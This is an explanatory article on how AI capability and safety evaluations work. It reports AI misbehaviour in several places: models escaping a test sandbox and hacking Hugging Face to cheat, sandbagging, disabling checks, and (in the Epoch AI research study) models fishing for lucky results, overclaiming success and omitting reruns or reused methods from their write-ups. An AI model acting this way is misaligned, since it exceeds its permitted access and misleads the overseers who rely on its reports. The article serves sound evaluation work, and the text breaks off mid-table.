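# What capability and safety evaluations of AI models are for

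## What safety evaluations are and how they came into use

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or the system around it. It measures a specific property, which may be what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections work. Developers, independent research groups and government institutes run these tests on the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The results help people decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and with what protections. The decision often depends on a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has promised to take a specific action.

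Language models need testing because of how developers build them. Programmers who write a payroll system know roughly what it does because they wrote each function. Developers of a language model choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, completes tasks well. Abilities such as translating Welsh or finding a security flaw in a web server come from this training, without anyone programming them directly. Inspecting the numbers doesn't yield a full list of these abilities, so developers have to run the model to find out what it can do.

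Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for evaluations. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take professional mathematicians hours or days. When it was announced in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao expected the problems to remain difficult for AI models for several years. A couple of months later, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%.

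A model's abilities also keep changing after the developer finishes training it, as users find better prompts, train it further or connect it to new software. The developer cannot foresee all of these changes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this as one reason outside tests are hard to design.

A benchmark is a kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare different models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls any single set of tasks an evaluation. Other people call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The wider sense is more useful because it includes testing done without a benchmark,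 such as when an expert spends a day trying to make a model misbehave.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it has good tools and prompts. For a model that prepares tax returns, this could mean testing whether it can fill in the form correctly when given the tax rules and a calculator. A propensity evaluation, or alignment evaluation, measures what the model tends to do when it could act well or badly, such as whether it asks for a missing receipt or makes up a figure. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model prevent harmful use. For example, it might test whether someone who has been refused a forged invoice can get one by claiming it is a prop for a school play.

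A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates dangerous capability from misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers and users intended. An obedient model may help a criminal, and a model with little dangerous capability may break rules in an effort to be useful. An incident in July 2026 involved both problems. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Hacking exercises measure the skill needed for such a break-in, but a hacking score would not have revealed the models' propensity to use that skill to cheat.

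Capability evaluators work hard at elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. They rewrite prompts, train the model on similar tasks, get around its refusals, and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. If they do too little of this, the score comes out too low, and a determined user may later draw out abilities that the testers missed. The AI Security Institute conceded that its own methods still fell far short of what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Scores can also come out too high if testers tune their prompts and scaffold on the same tasks they score, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

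Propensity evaluations, by contrast, aim to show what a model would do in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, complicates this because it may change how the model behaves. Some models write as they work that they may be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report such statements, but a model may detect a test without writing that it has.

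The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry body's attempt at common terms, places tests of maximum capability before the developer adds guardrails, when the model performs at its strongest. Safeguard tests come afterwards, and again whenever the developer changes the training data, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger product. Safeguard tests alone are not enough, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a great deal of information about them, and refusals can fail.

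Some researchers divide the field differently. Grey and Segerie replace the safeguards category with "control", which covers whether safety measures still work when the model itself tries to get round them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mainly distinguishes tests of a model's output from tests of its effect on people. This distinction matters for methods because showing that a model can supply a piece of information is much cheaper than finding out whether the information helps anyone.

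### How the tests work and what they cost

Question sets require the fewest resources of any evaluation method. Testers give the model a long list of multiple-choice or open-ended questions and score the answers automatically. For open-ended questions, a second language model often does the marking, using a rubric from subject experts. The AI Security Institute allowed a few days for a round of light automated tests, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Question sets cover a wide range of material and produce scores that can be compared across models. However, they do not reproduce real use, and the institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. CSET points out that acing an exam does not always mean that a student can apply the subject. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for.

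In an agent task, the model has to do something rather than answer a question. It works through many steps inside a scaffold, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the tester checks whether it reached the goal. In one common format, borrowed from hacking competitions, the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. Unlike question sets, agent tasks can show whether a model can complete a long job on its own. They also take more work, because testers need an environment that is both realistic and sealed, and someone has to read the logs, since models do find shortcuts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several, including searching for the answers online and disabling checks that the model's work would otherwise fail.

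Red-teaming is open-ended probing in which people or models try to bring out bad behaviour. Some experts at the AI Security Institute took a specific scenario, such as a particular crime, and tested whether the model would help with each step. Others started from a loose goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explored how far the model could get. Testers use red-teaming to find faults that nobody thought to put in a question set. But expert time is expensive, red-teaming covers few areas, and testers usually try each scenario only once, so a finding shows that a fault exists but gives little idea of how common it is. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats red-teaming as a way to pick out risks to measure more systematically later.

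An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. One group gets the model, a control group gets only a web search, and the difference between their results is an estimate of what the model adds. This comes closest to what most people want to know, which is whether the model makes anyone more dangerous. The answer can depend heavily on the task, since a model that helps people write a lab protocol may not help them carry it out. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage lab work.

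Uplift studies are slow and hard to run, so nobody can do one for every model and every danger. Organisers must recruit participants, find a harmless task that still resembles the harmful one, and account for large differences between participants. In an earlier study of planning for biological attacks, which CSET cites, participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

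Scores from any evaluation method need to be compared with a baseline, either a human result or an earlier model's. Ten per cent on a very hard test could be dismal or alarming, depending on how specialists do. An uplift study already includes a baseline, its control group, which accounts for part of the study's extra cost.

Because time before a release is short, the AI Security Institute planned to use the methods in sequence, starting with automated tests. If these showed a notable jump in a worrying area, staff would spend another week or two on tailored elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The most serious findings would lead to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. The first step is the weak point, because if the automated tests miss an ability, staff won't run the slower ones. The institute listed this as an open scientific question.

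### From digit recognition to government test teams

Benchmarks are older than concerns about dangerous models. Grey and Segerie begin their history of benchmarks in 1998 with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Its makers centred every digit, scaled them all to the same size, and took the training and test digits from different writers, so researchers could meaningfully compare one team's 95% accuracy with another's 98%. ImageNet followed in 2009 with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Language models later got their own tests, including MMLU in 2020, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Scores on such tests tend to rise until they reach saturation, meaning they are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Researchers then build harder tests.

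These tests measured progress, and a low score meant only that there was work left to do. Once developers were selling general-purpose models to the public, a low score could also be reassuring. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how red-teaming and uplift studies joined the benchmarks, and how poor results on all of them were for a while an implicit argument that release was safe. That argument weakens as models improve.

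Outside testing of frontier models began in earnest in 2023. TIME reported that Beth Barnes had left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Her group, now called METR, ran early tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR has since said that no one should call this work an audit. Its staff were bound by confidentiality agreements and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect deployment.

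An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks an organisation or its product against a standard or claim and may use evaluation results as part of the evidence. A guest on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, observed that an audit can cover a company's practices and how its staff work, which testing the model alone would not. Audits of AI are not a mature practice either. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) finds that red-teaming and case-by-case audits both fall well short of making systematic assessment and accountability possible.

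An evaluation also doesn't certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for outside testers to give confident assurances that a particular system is safe. Grey and Segerie point out that a test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. When a model fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the right prompt.

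Governments became involved in safety evaluations at the end of 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute began building its test team that November, and the United States set up its own institute. A former staff member of the American institute told Lawfare that its mandate was to advance the science of AI safety through guidelines, research and testing before deployment, and that other countries followed once they saw what Britain and the United States were doing. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes.

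The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change reflects a change in vocabulary more than in subject, because the federal government now says "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

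### Who runs the tests now

Developers test their own models, to which they have the fullest access, and also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes three arrangements in use since GPT-4: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field.

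Independent evaluators include METR and Apollo Research. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. That is too late to catch problems during training or in a company's internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in arose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that leading developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research, METR and the company Goodfire, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges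 that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

The US government's CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, although its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House too, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its remit includes unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In June, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before and after deployment. The centre also writes guidance, and on 24 November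 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, open for comment until February 2027. The US therefore has no settled standard yet for uplift studies of AI, even though they use the evaluation method with the longest history in other sciences.

Most of this outside testing depends on developers' permission. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as resting on their voluntary cooperation. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download them, so a tester needs computers and staff but not the developer's consent. According to NIST, the American centre evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

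## Deciding what a test result has to settle

A test score means little unless it's clear which decision it will inform. A developer deciding whether to start a training run needs a claim about a model that doesn't exist yet, while a security team needs one about what a thief could do with a model the company already has. The same score may support one of these claims and be useless for the other, so testers should decide which claim they need to support before they choose a test.

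### The decisions and the claims they need

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early list of these decisions in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted evaluations to inform training, deployment, security and what developers tell outsiders. They focused on very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths, and left out the ordinary mistakes of an incompetent model.

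Before a large training run, a developer can test only weaker models and try to forecast the planned model's results. It can then test the model itself at intervals during the run. It needs to establish that the model won't reach a dangerous capability before the next test. If the results are worrying, Shevlane and colleagues say the developer should delay or pause the run, study the cause, change the training method, or settle for a smaller model. They warn that the change should fix the underlying problem and not just the score. A pass is weak evidence once the developer has trained the model to pass that test.

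The claim behind a release is about a model and its protections when particular people use it. Giving access to two hundred vetted biologists requires less evidence than giving it to anyone who can pay. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend widening access gradually, monitoring how people use the model, and writing new tests when something unexpected happens. They also think some internal uses might need testing beforehand, since a coding assistant could insert subtle vulnerabilities into its developer's software.

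Security decisions need a different claim again. How closely a company should guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, depends on what a thief could do with them. A capable thief can train the model not to refuse requests, so the relevant claim is about what the model can do at full strength with no protections. A good result on a safeguard evaluation is irrelevant to that claim. Shevlane and colleagues also count the model itself among the possible attackers, which requires a claim about what it could do from inside the company's systems.

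The AI Security Institute, writing as an outsider, saw verifying companies' claims about their models as one benefit of independent testing. A claim is verified only if testers seriously try to refute it and fail, which requires access. The institute asks for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and the means to train the model further. An outside tester who finds no dangerous ability without this access has only repeated the developer's test with fewer tools.

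Developers may have reasons to publish less than they know. Shevlane and colleagues worried that detailed capability results could tip off competitors, who might rush their own releases. As a compromise, they suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems but report capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. This protects commercial secrets, but readers can't tell how far below the threshold a model is.

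A test result has to settle the least when it is used to improve safeguards. If a tester finds one attack that reliably gets a forbidden answer, the developer can work on a fix without knowing the average failure rate.

Governments preparing for the effects of AI need to know what models can do now and how quickly that is changing. A single model's exact score matters less to them than how scores on the same test change over time. The institute wants such tests to give some warning before a model crosses a threshold, so it suggests giving partial credit for incomplete solutions or splitting hard tasks into stages. Officials can then see models progress from completing two stages out of ten to five and then seven, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would show only failures until a model completed the whole task.

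### From a feared harm to a result that counts

Suppose the worry is that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers have to turn that worry into a number, which takes five steps.

1. **Pathway to harm.** Experts write down how the harm would come about: who the attacker is, and what they would have to obtain, learn and do. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling. It often requires secret information about real attackers, which gives government testers an advantage.
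2. **Capability.** The experts look for the places where the attacker would get stuck, and ask what a model would have to do to get them moving again. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls these places bottlenecks and uses hands-on laboratory skill as an example.
3. **Proxy task.** Testing the real thing would be dangerous, so testers choose a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as a laboratory protocol on a safe organism.
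4. **Threshold.** The developer states the level of capability at which it will act, and what it will do. Here it might promise stronger safeguards if the model could give a novice significant help with the laboratory work.
5. **Result that counts.** The testers fix the score on the proxy task that they will treat as crossing the threshold. They might choose "novices with the model finish the protocol at least half as often as trained technicians".

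A threshold describes something in the world, so developers have to judge what test score would show that a model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts of an assessment. Developers sometimes use expert performance as the cutoff. If a novice working with the model still does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, they conclude that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people well below expert level pose little danger. If a developer has run a realistic simulation of the whole attack, it can check which scores on proxy tests went with success in the simulation. Otherwise it has to rely on expert opinion and allow a margin for error.

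The choice of proxy depends on whether the testers want to reassure people or raise an alarm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that a proxy can reassure only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A test of laboratory protocols fails this condition if an attacker could pay a contractor to do the laboratory work, because a model that is very bad at protocols could still be dangerous. For an alarm, success at the proxy should make success at the real task likely. A virology quiz is better for reassurance than for alarm, because a model that knows no virology probably won't help an attacker much, but one that knows a lot may still be useless for laboratory work.

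One proxy is rarely enough. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about the others. The institute also tries to match the test to the attacker. If the pathway involves an inexperienced person, the prompts should read as if one wrote them, and testers can take such prompts from records of real conversations.

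The institute does all this before it gets access to the model. Its staff write and review the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Researchers call this preregistration. The institute adopted it mostly for practical reasons, since a release may be days away, which leaves little time to check the work. Preregistration also makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the score. When the institute described its approach, tying each threshold to a set of tests and results was still a long-term goal, although company policies and laws now attach duties to thresholds of this kind.

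### Three tiers of testing

No one has the resources to test every model in depth on every pathway. The AI Security Institute piloted a three-tier sequence of tests, from quick automated ones to full red-teaming. The tiers differ in how strong a claim they can support.

The institute rates the automated tests in Tier 1 as low in accuracy and has little confidence that they bring out the best a model can do. A Tier 1 result can therefore justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

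In Tier 2, staff also invent new attacks and closely read individual successes and failures. This is the level where the institute expects to reach meaningful conclusions. It keeps Tier 3 for very deep assessments of the most alarming cases.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, describes a similar progression. A developer first compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can usually stop there. If it doesn't, the developer tests for specific bottlenecks, and if none remain, it may simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish, with and without the model. Comparing the new model with an older one takes little effort, but any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the judgment of the new one.

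In both schemes, an early result that wrongly clears a model can end the inquiry. The Forum reports that many developers partly guard against this by setting in advance a rise in scores or a length of time that will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from the threshold.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a test server, that proves it can, whatever researchers later discover about prompts or tools. If it fails, the cause may be inability, a poor prompt, a refusal, or a scaffold without a tool that the task required. The model may even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

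Weak elicitation can make a test greatly understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that asks models to exploit security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

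The problem persists with newer models. In 2026 OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to work out. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game afresh each time. It also cut off older moves as the record grew. Changing these two settings tripled the score. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is mechanical and other testers can check it.

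A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses. For the same model, OpenAI published a curve of performance at different levels of reasoning effort, where earlier reports might have given one figure. If the curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, the top score is not the best the model can do.

Successes need checking too, because a model may have seen the answer in its training data or found a way around the task. In either case, it may not have the ability the test is named for. Even a real success doesn't show how the model will do elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model scoring 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions should score about 60% on more questions from the same set, but real work doesn't come from a standard set. It may be harder, or allow an approach that the testers never considered.

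### How far a claim of inability can go

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, conclude from this asymmetry that behavioural tests can give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Someone may later train it further, build a better scaffold or find a new way of using it. A model may also narrowly fail each part of a dangerous task in testing, then pick up what it lacks from material in the prompt. More thorough testing would raise the lower bound, but in their view it still couldn't establish an upper one.

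They apply this differently to misuse and to models acting on their own. A human attacker can use only the abilities that a human can draw out of the model, so evaluators just need to find more of them than attackers will. Evaluators can have advantages such as a version that doesn't refuse requests and permission to train it for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. Those advantages largely disappear if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

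A misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had brought out. It might also hide those abilities during the test. Some researchers propose training a model on the task to bring out its full ability, but this works only when people can provide examples of success, which they can't do for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

The argument applies even more strongly to claims about future models, which training decisions depend on. Developers look for a precursor, a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop training when they see it. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be shorter than the time between tests. The same improvement may also produce both abilities at once. Developers cannot yet measure the gap in advance, or even show that it exists.

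The industry's reply is that a decision rarely requires an absolute upper bound. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation to what the likely attackers could achieve with their money, skill and alternatives. Testers should use versions of the model with few refusals, since even attackers with modest resources can often get around them. They should also allow for later improvements in technique and treat the result as valid for a limited time. The resulting claim might be, "As of June, novices using public tools could not get this model to take them through the laboratory work, and we will test again in six months." Further evidence could still prove that claim wrong, but it is specific enough to act on.

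This reply largely succeeds for misuse, and Barnett and Thiergart concede as much in principle. But they doubt that anyone does the work well enough, and they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out all that the models can do. The Forum admits that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and that an attacker could combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at details. The reply is much weaker for a model acting on its own, because there is no human attacker whose resources testers could use as a guide to when to stop.

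Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers state and justify the assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The three main assumptions for an existing model are that the evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the list. The proposal answers a common complaint that developers report low scores and conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart find the same gap in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which they read as tacitly assuming that a model is safe to deploy if evaluators can't get it to do the proxy tasks.

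The industry's own guidance supports part of the complaint. The Frontier Model Forum says an assessment report may explain how the developer chose its thresholds and why a given performance does or doesn't remove a bottleneck. It also concedes that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they should. If a developer reports a virology score of 40% and calls the model safe without saying what score would have changed the verdict, readers can't judge the claim.

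Barnett and Thiergart also want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They acknowledge that nobody currently knows how to justify several of the assumptions about autonomous models. Applied strictly, the rule would stop all work on the most capable models. A reader who finds that too drastic can still accept the case for disclosure.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) made a limited claim and gave its reasons. METR was especially unsure of its estimate of the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task that a model can complete, and did not regard any of its figures as robust. It nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model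 was not far ahead of its rivals. Because METR gave these reasons, readers can also see a weakness in them, which is that the other scores came from OpenAI.

### What a thousand clean trials allow

Sampling error limits claims of safety even when elicitation isn't in doubt. If a model behaves well on all 1,000 test requests, its true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above.

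If a model fails each request independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^1000. A model with *p* = 0.003 would pass the whole test about 5% of the time, and a worse model would pass less often. So after 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. For any large number *n* of trials with no failures, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

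If people make a million similar requests a day, an upper bound of three failures in a thousand allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original thousand trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 1,000.

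Whether 3,000 matters depends on the kind of failure. It may be tolerable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it is deleting a customer's files. In that case, a developer would want a second protection that doesn't depend on the model behaving well, such as a backup or a human check.

The calculation also makes several assumptions, and most of them flatter the model when they fail:

- **The trials are independent.** If the testers wrote 50 requests and reworded each one twenty times, they may have something closer to 50 trials than 1,000. The bound would then be about 6 in 100.
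- **The test requests resemble real ones.** A thousand polite questions say little about users who are trying to cause trouble. Someone who finds a prompt that works can also send it again and again, or post it online.
- **The scoring catches every failure.** If the scorer overlooks half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles.
- **The model and its surroundings stay the same.** A new tool or another round of training makes it a different system. The model must also behave as it would in ordinary use, which it may not do if it can tell that it is in a test.

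More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct for weak elicitation. A thousand failed attempts with a bad scaffold are good evidence that the model fails with that scaffold, but GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows show that a model may still succeed with a better one.

### A test of whether models can do AI research

Many of these difficulties arose in a study that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Developers say they are building automated AI researchers, and a model that could improve AI without human help might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Existing tests covered parts of the job, such as writing software or raising a given score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that such tests stick to narrow tasks with easily checked answers, while much research is less tidy. Epoch wanted to know whether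 a model could carry out a whole project, from idea to finished experiment.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to invent something that people had already invented but that the model had never seen. The invention was SDPO, a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026. Language models often learn mathematics and programming by trial and error, with a single number as the reward for each attempt. That number shows whether the attempt succeeded but not where it went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without needing a separate teacher model.

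Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used for AI training. It cut them off from the internet and asked them to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch scored each model by the share of SDPO's improvement that it achieved.

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and part of the gain came from something the task's rules didn't allow. Epoch corrected for both and put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods that weren't new to Sol. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

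Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A reader who relied on the write-ups would have thought both models had succeeded. Human researchers had to check everything, which removed some of the benefit of automating the work.

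Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. Their study shows that these two models, with this setup and budget, did not match SDPO, a human invention. The wider conclusion is less certain because, as with other failed tests, a better scaffold or more computing might have helped. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, since it worked well enough to publish, and many capable researchers given the same assignment would probably have failed to match it too. But the test was easier than real research in one way, because Epoch had already chosen the problem for the models.

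By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models were available, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its submission didn't mention the method, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the models with access to the answer matched the original result.

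Astra's higher score therefore can't show that newer models are better at discovery, because Astra had no need to discover anything. The failures are easier to interpret, because a model that knows the method and still can't match its results has trouble with execution, whatever it might be capable of inventing. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test. To measure invention fairly, it will need a method published after each new model's training data ends. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

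## Turning a safety concern into something that can be scored

Many people worry that language models make things up, but this worry is too vague to score. It doesn't specify which mistakes count or what the model should have done instead. Testers turn it into a number in seven steps: they name the property, list the behaviours that would show it, write tasks, fix a scoring rule, add a baseline, check the graders against human experts, and keep some of the tasks secret. A poor choice at any step can produce a score that is precise but doesn't measure the intended property.

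### Choosing what to measure

No team can test for everything. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, to ask which results would change the next step. A test isn't worth running if every possible score would lead to the same next step.

One writer on AI safety has proposed four more criteria. Testers should be able to measure the property rigorously. The test should be informative across a wide range of ability, not only around a single pass mark. The property should worry people who don't already share the testers' views about AI, and a bad result should prompt a useful response.

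A model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer does well on all four criteria. Testers can check its answers against facts, the rate of guessing can rise or fall gradually, and many people outside AI research care about the problem. Developers can respond by rewarding "I don't know" during training. A test of whether a model will transform the economy would do badly, because the answer depends as much on society and how people use the model as on the model itself.

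These criteria favour whatever is easy to measure, which may not be what matters most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly warns in its 2026 guidance that testers who decide to automate grading drift towards properties that a machine can score. It therefore wants them to treat automation as a design decision that needs its own justification. A rough measure of a serious danger may be more useful than a good measure of something minor.

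### From a worry about guessing to a test

The complaint that a model makes things up combines two properties: not knowing the answer and answering anyway. A developer can reduce ignorance with more training data or a search tool, but a model that guesses has to learn to admit what it doesn't know. The network advises testers to define a property precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the property's components separately. Here the property is guessing when the model doesn't know the answer, a definition that leaves out faulty reasoning and false summaries of a document the model has been given.

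Many benchmarks are weak at this first step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.

Next, the testers list the behaviours that count as guessing and as declining. "I don't know" is clearly declining, and a confident wrong date is clearly a guess. Other answers are harder to classify, such as one that is nearly right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers to 6,000 factual questions into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. An answer counts as not attempted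 only if the model gives no answer, so a wrong figure with a warning attached would presumably count the same as a confident one, and testers who care about that difference need another category.

The tasks in an evaluation determine which situations its score covers, and small changes in their wording can change the score a lot. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist. The models gave false answers 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

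Ambiguous questions can make a knowledgeable model look like it is guessing. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write and revise their questions. It discarded a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price, and added a year and a court to a question about a legal case. They also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. Hard questions give models many chances to guess, but they aren't representative of what people ask, so how often models guess on this set isn't how often they guess in ordinary use.

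The instructions are part of the task too. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and they add that declining is better than being wrong. A model that declines under those instructions may still guess when a user gives no such instructions. Testers who want to know how the model behaves in ordinary use should also ask the questions without them.

### The scoring rule

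Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 240 wrong, and declines 160. Model B gets 500 right and 50 wrong, and declines 450. Define the guessing rate as

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly.

Model A failed to answer 400 questions correctly and guessed on 240 of them, so its guessing rate is 60%. Model B failed on 500 and guessed on 50, so its guessing rate is 10%. Model A is more accurate, at 60% to 50%, but Model B has a much better guessing rate.

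Jackson and colleagues use the same formula, which they call the "hallucination rate", and include partially correct answers in the denominator. They also report an index, the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. The table also includes two invented models to show where each measure is misleading.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Right minus wrong, per 100 |
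|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 240 | 160 | 60% | 60% | 36 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 450 | 50% | 10% | 45 |
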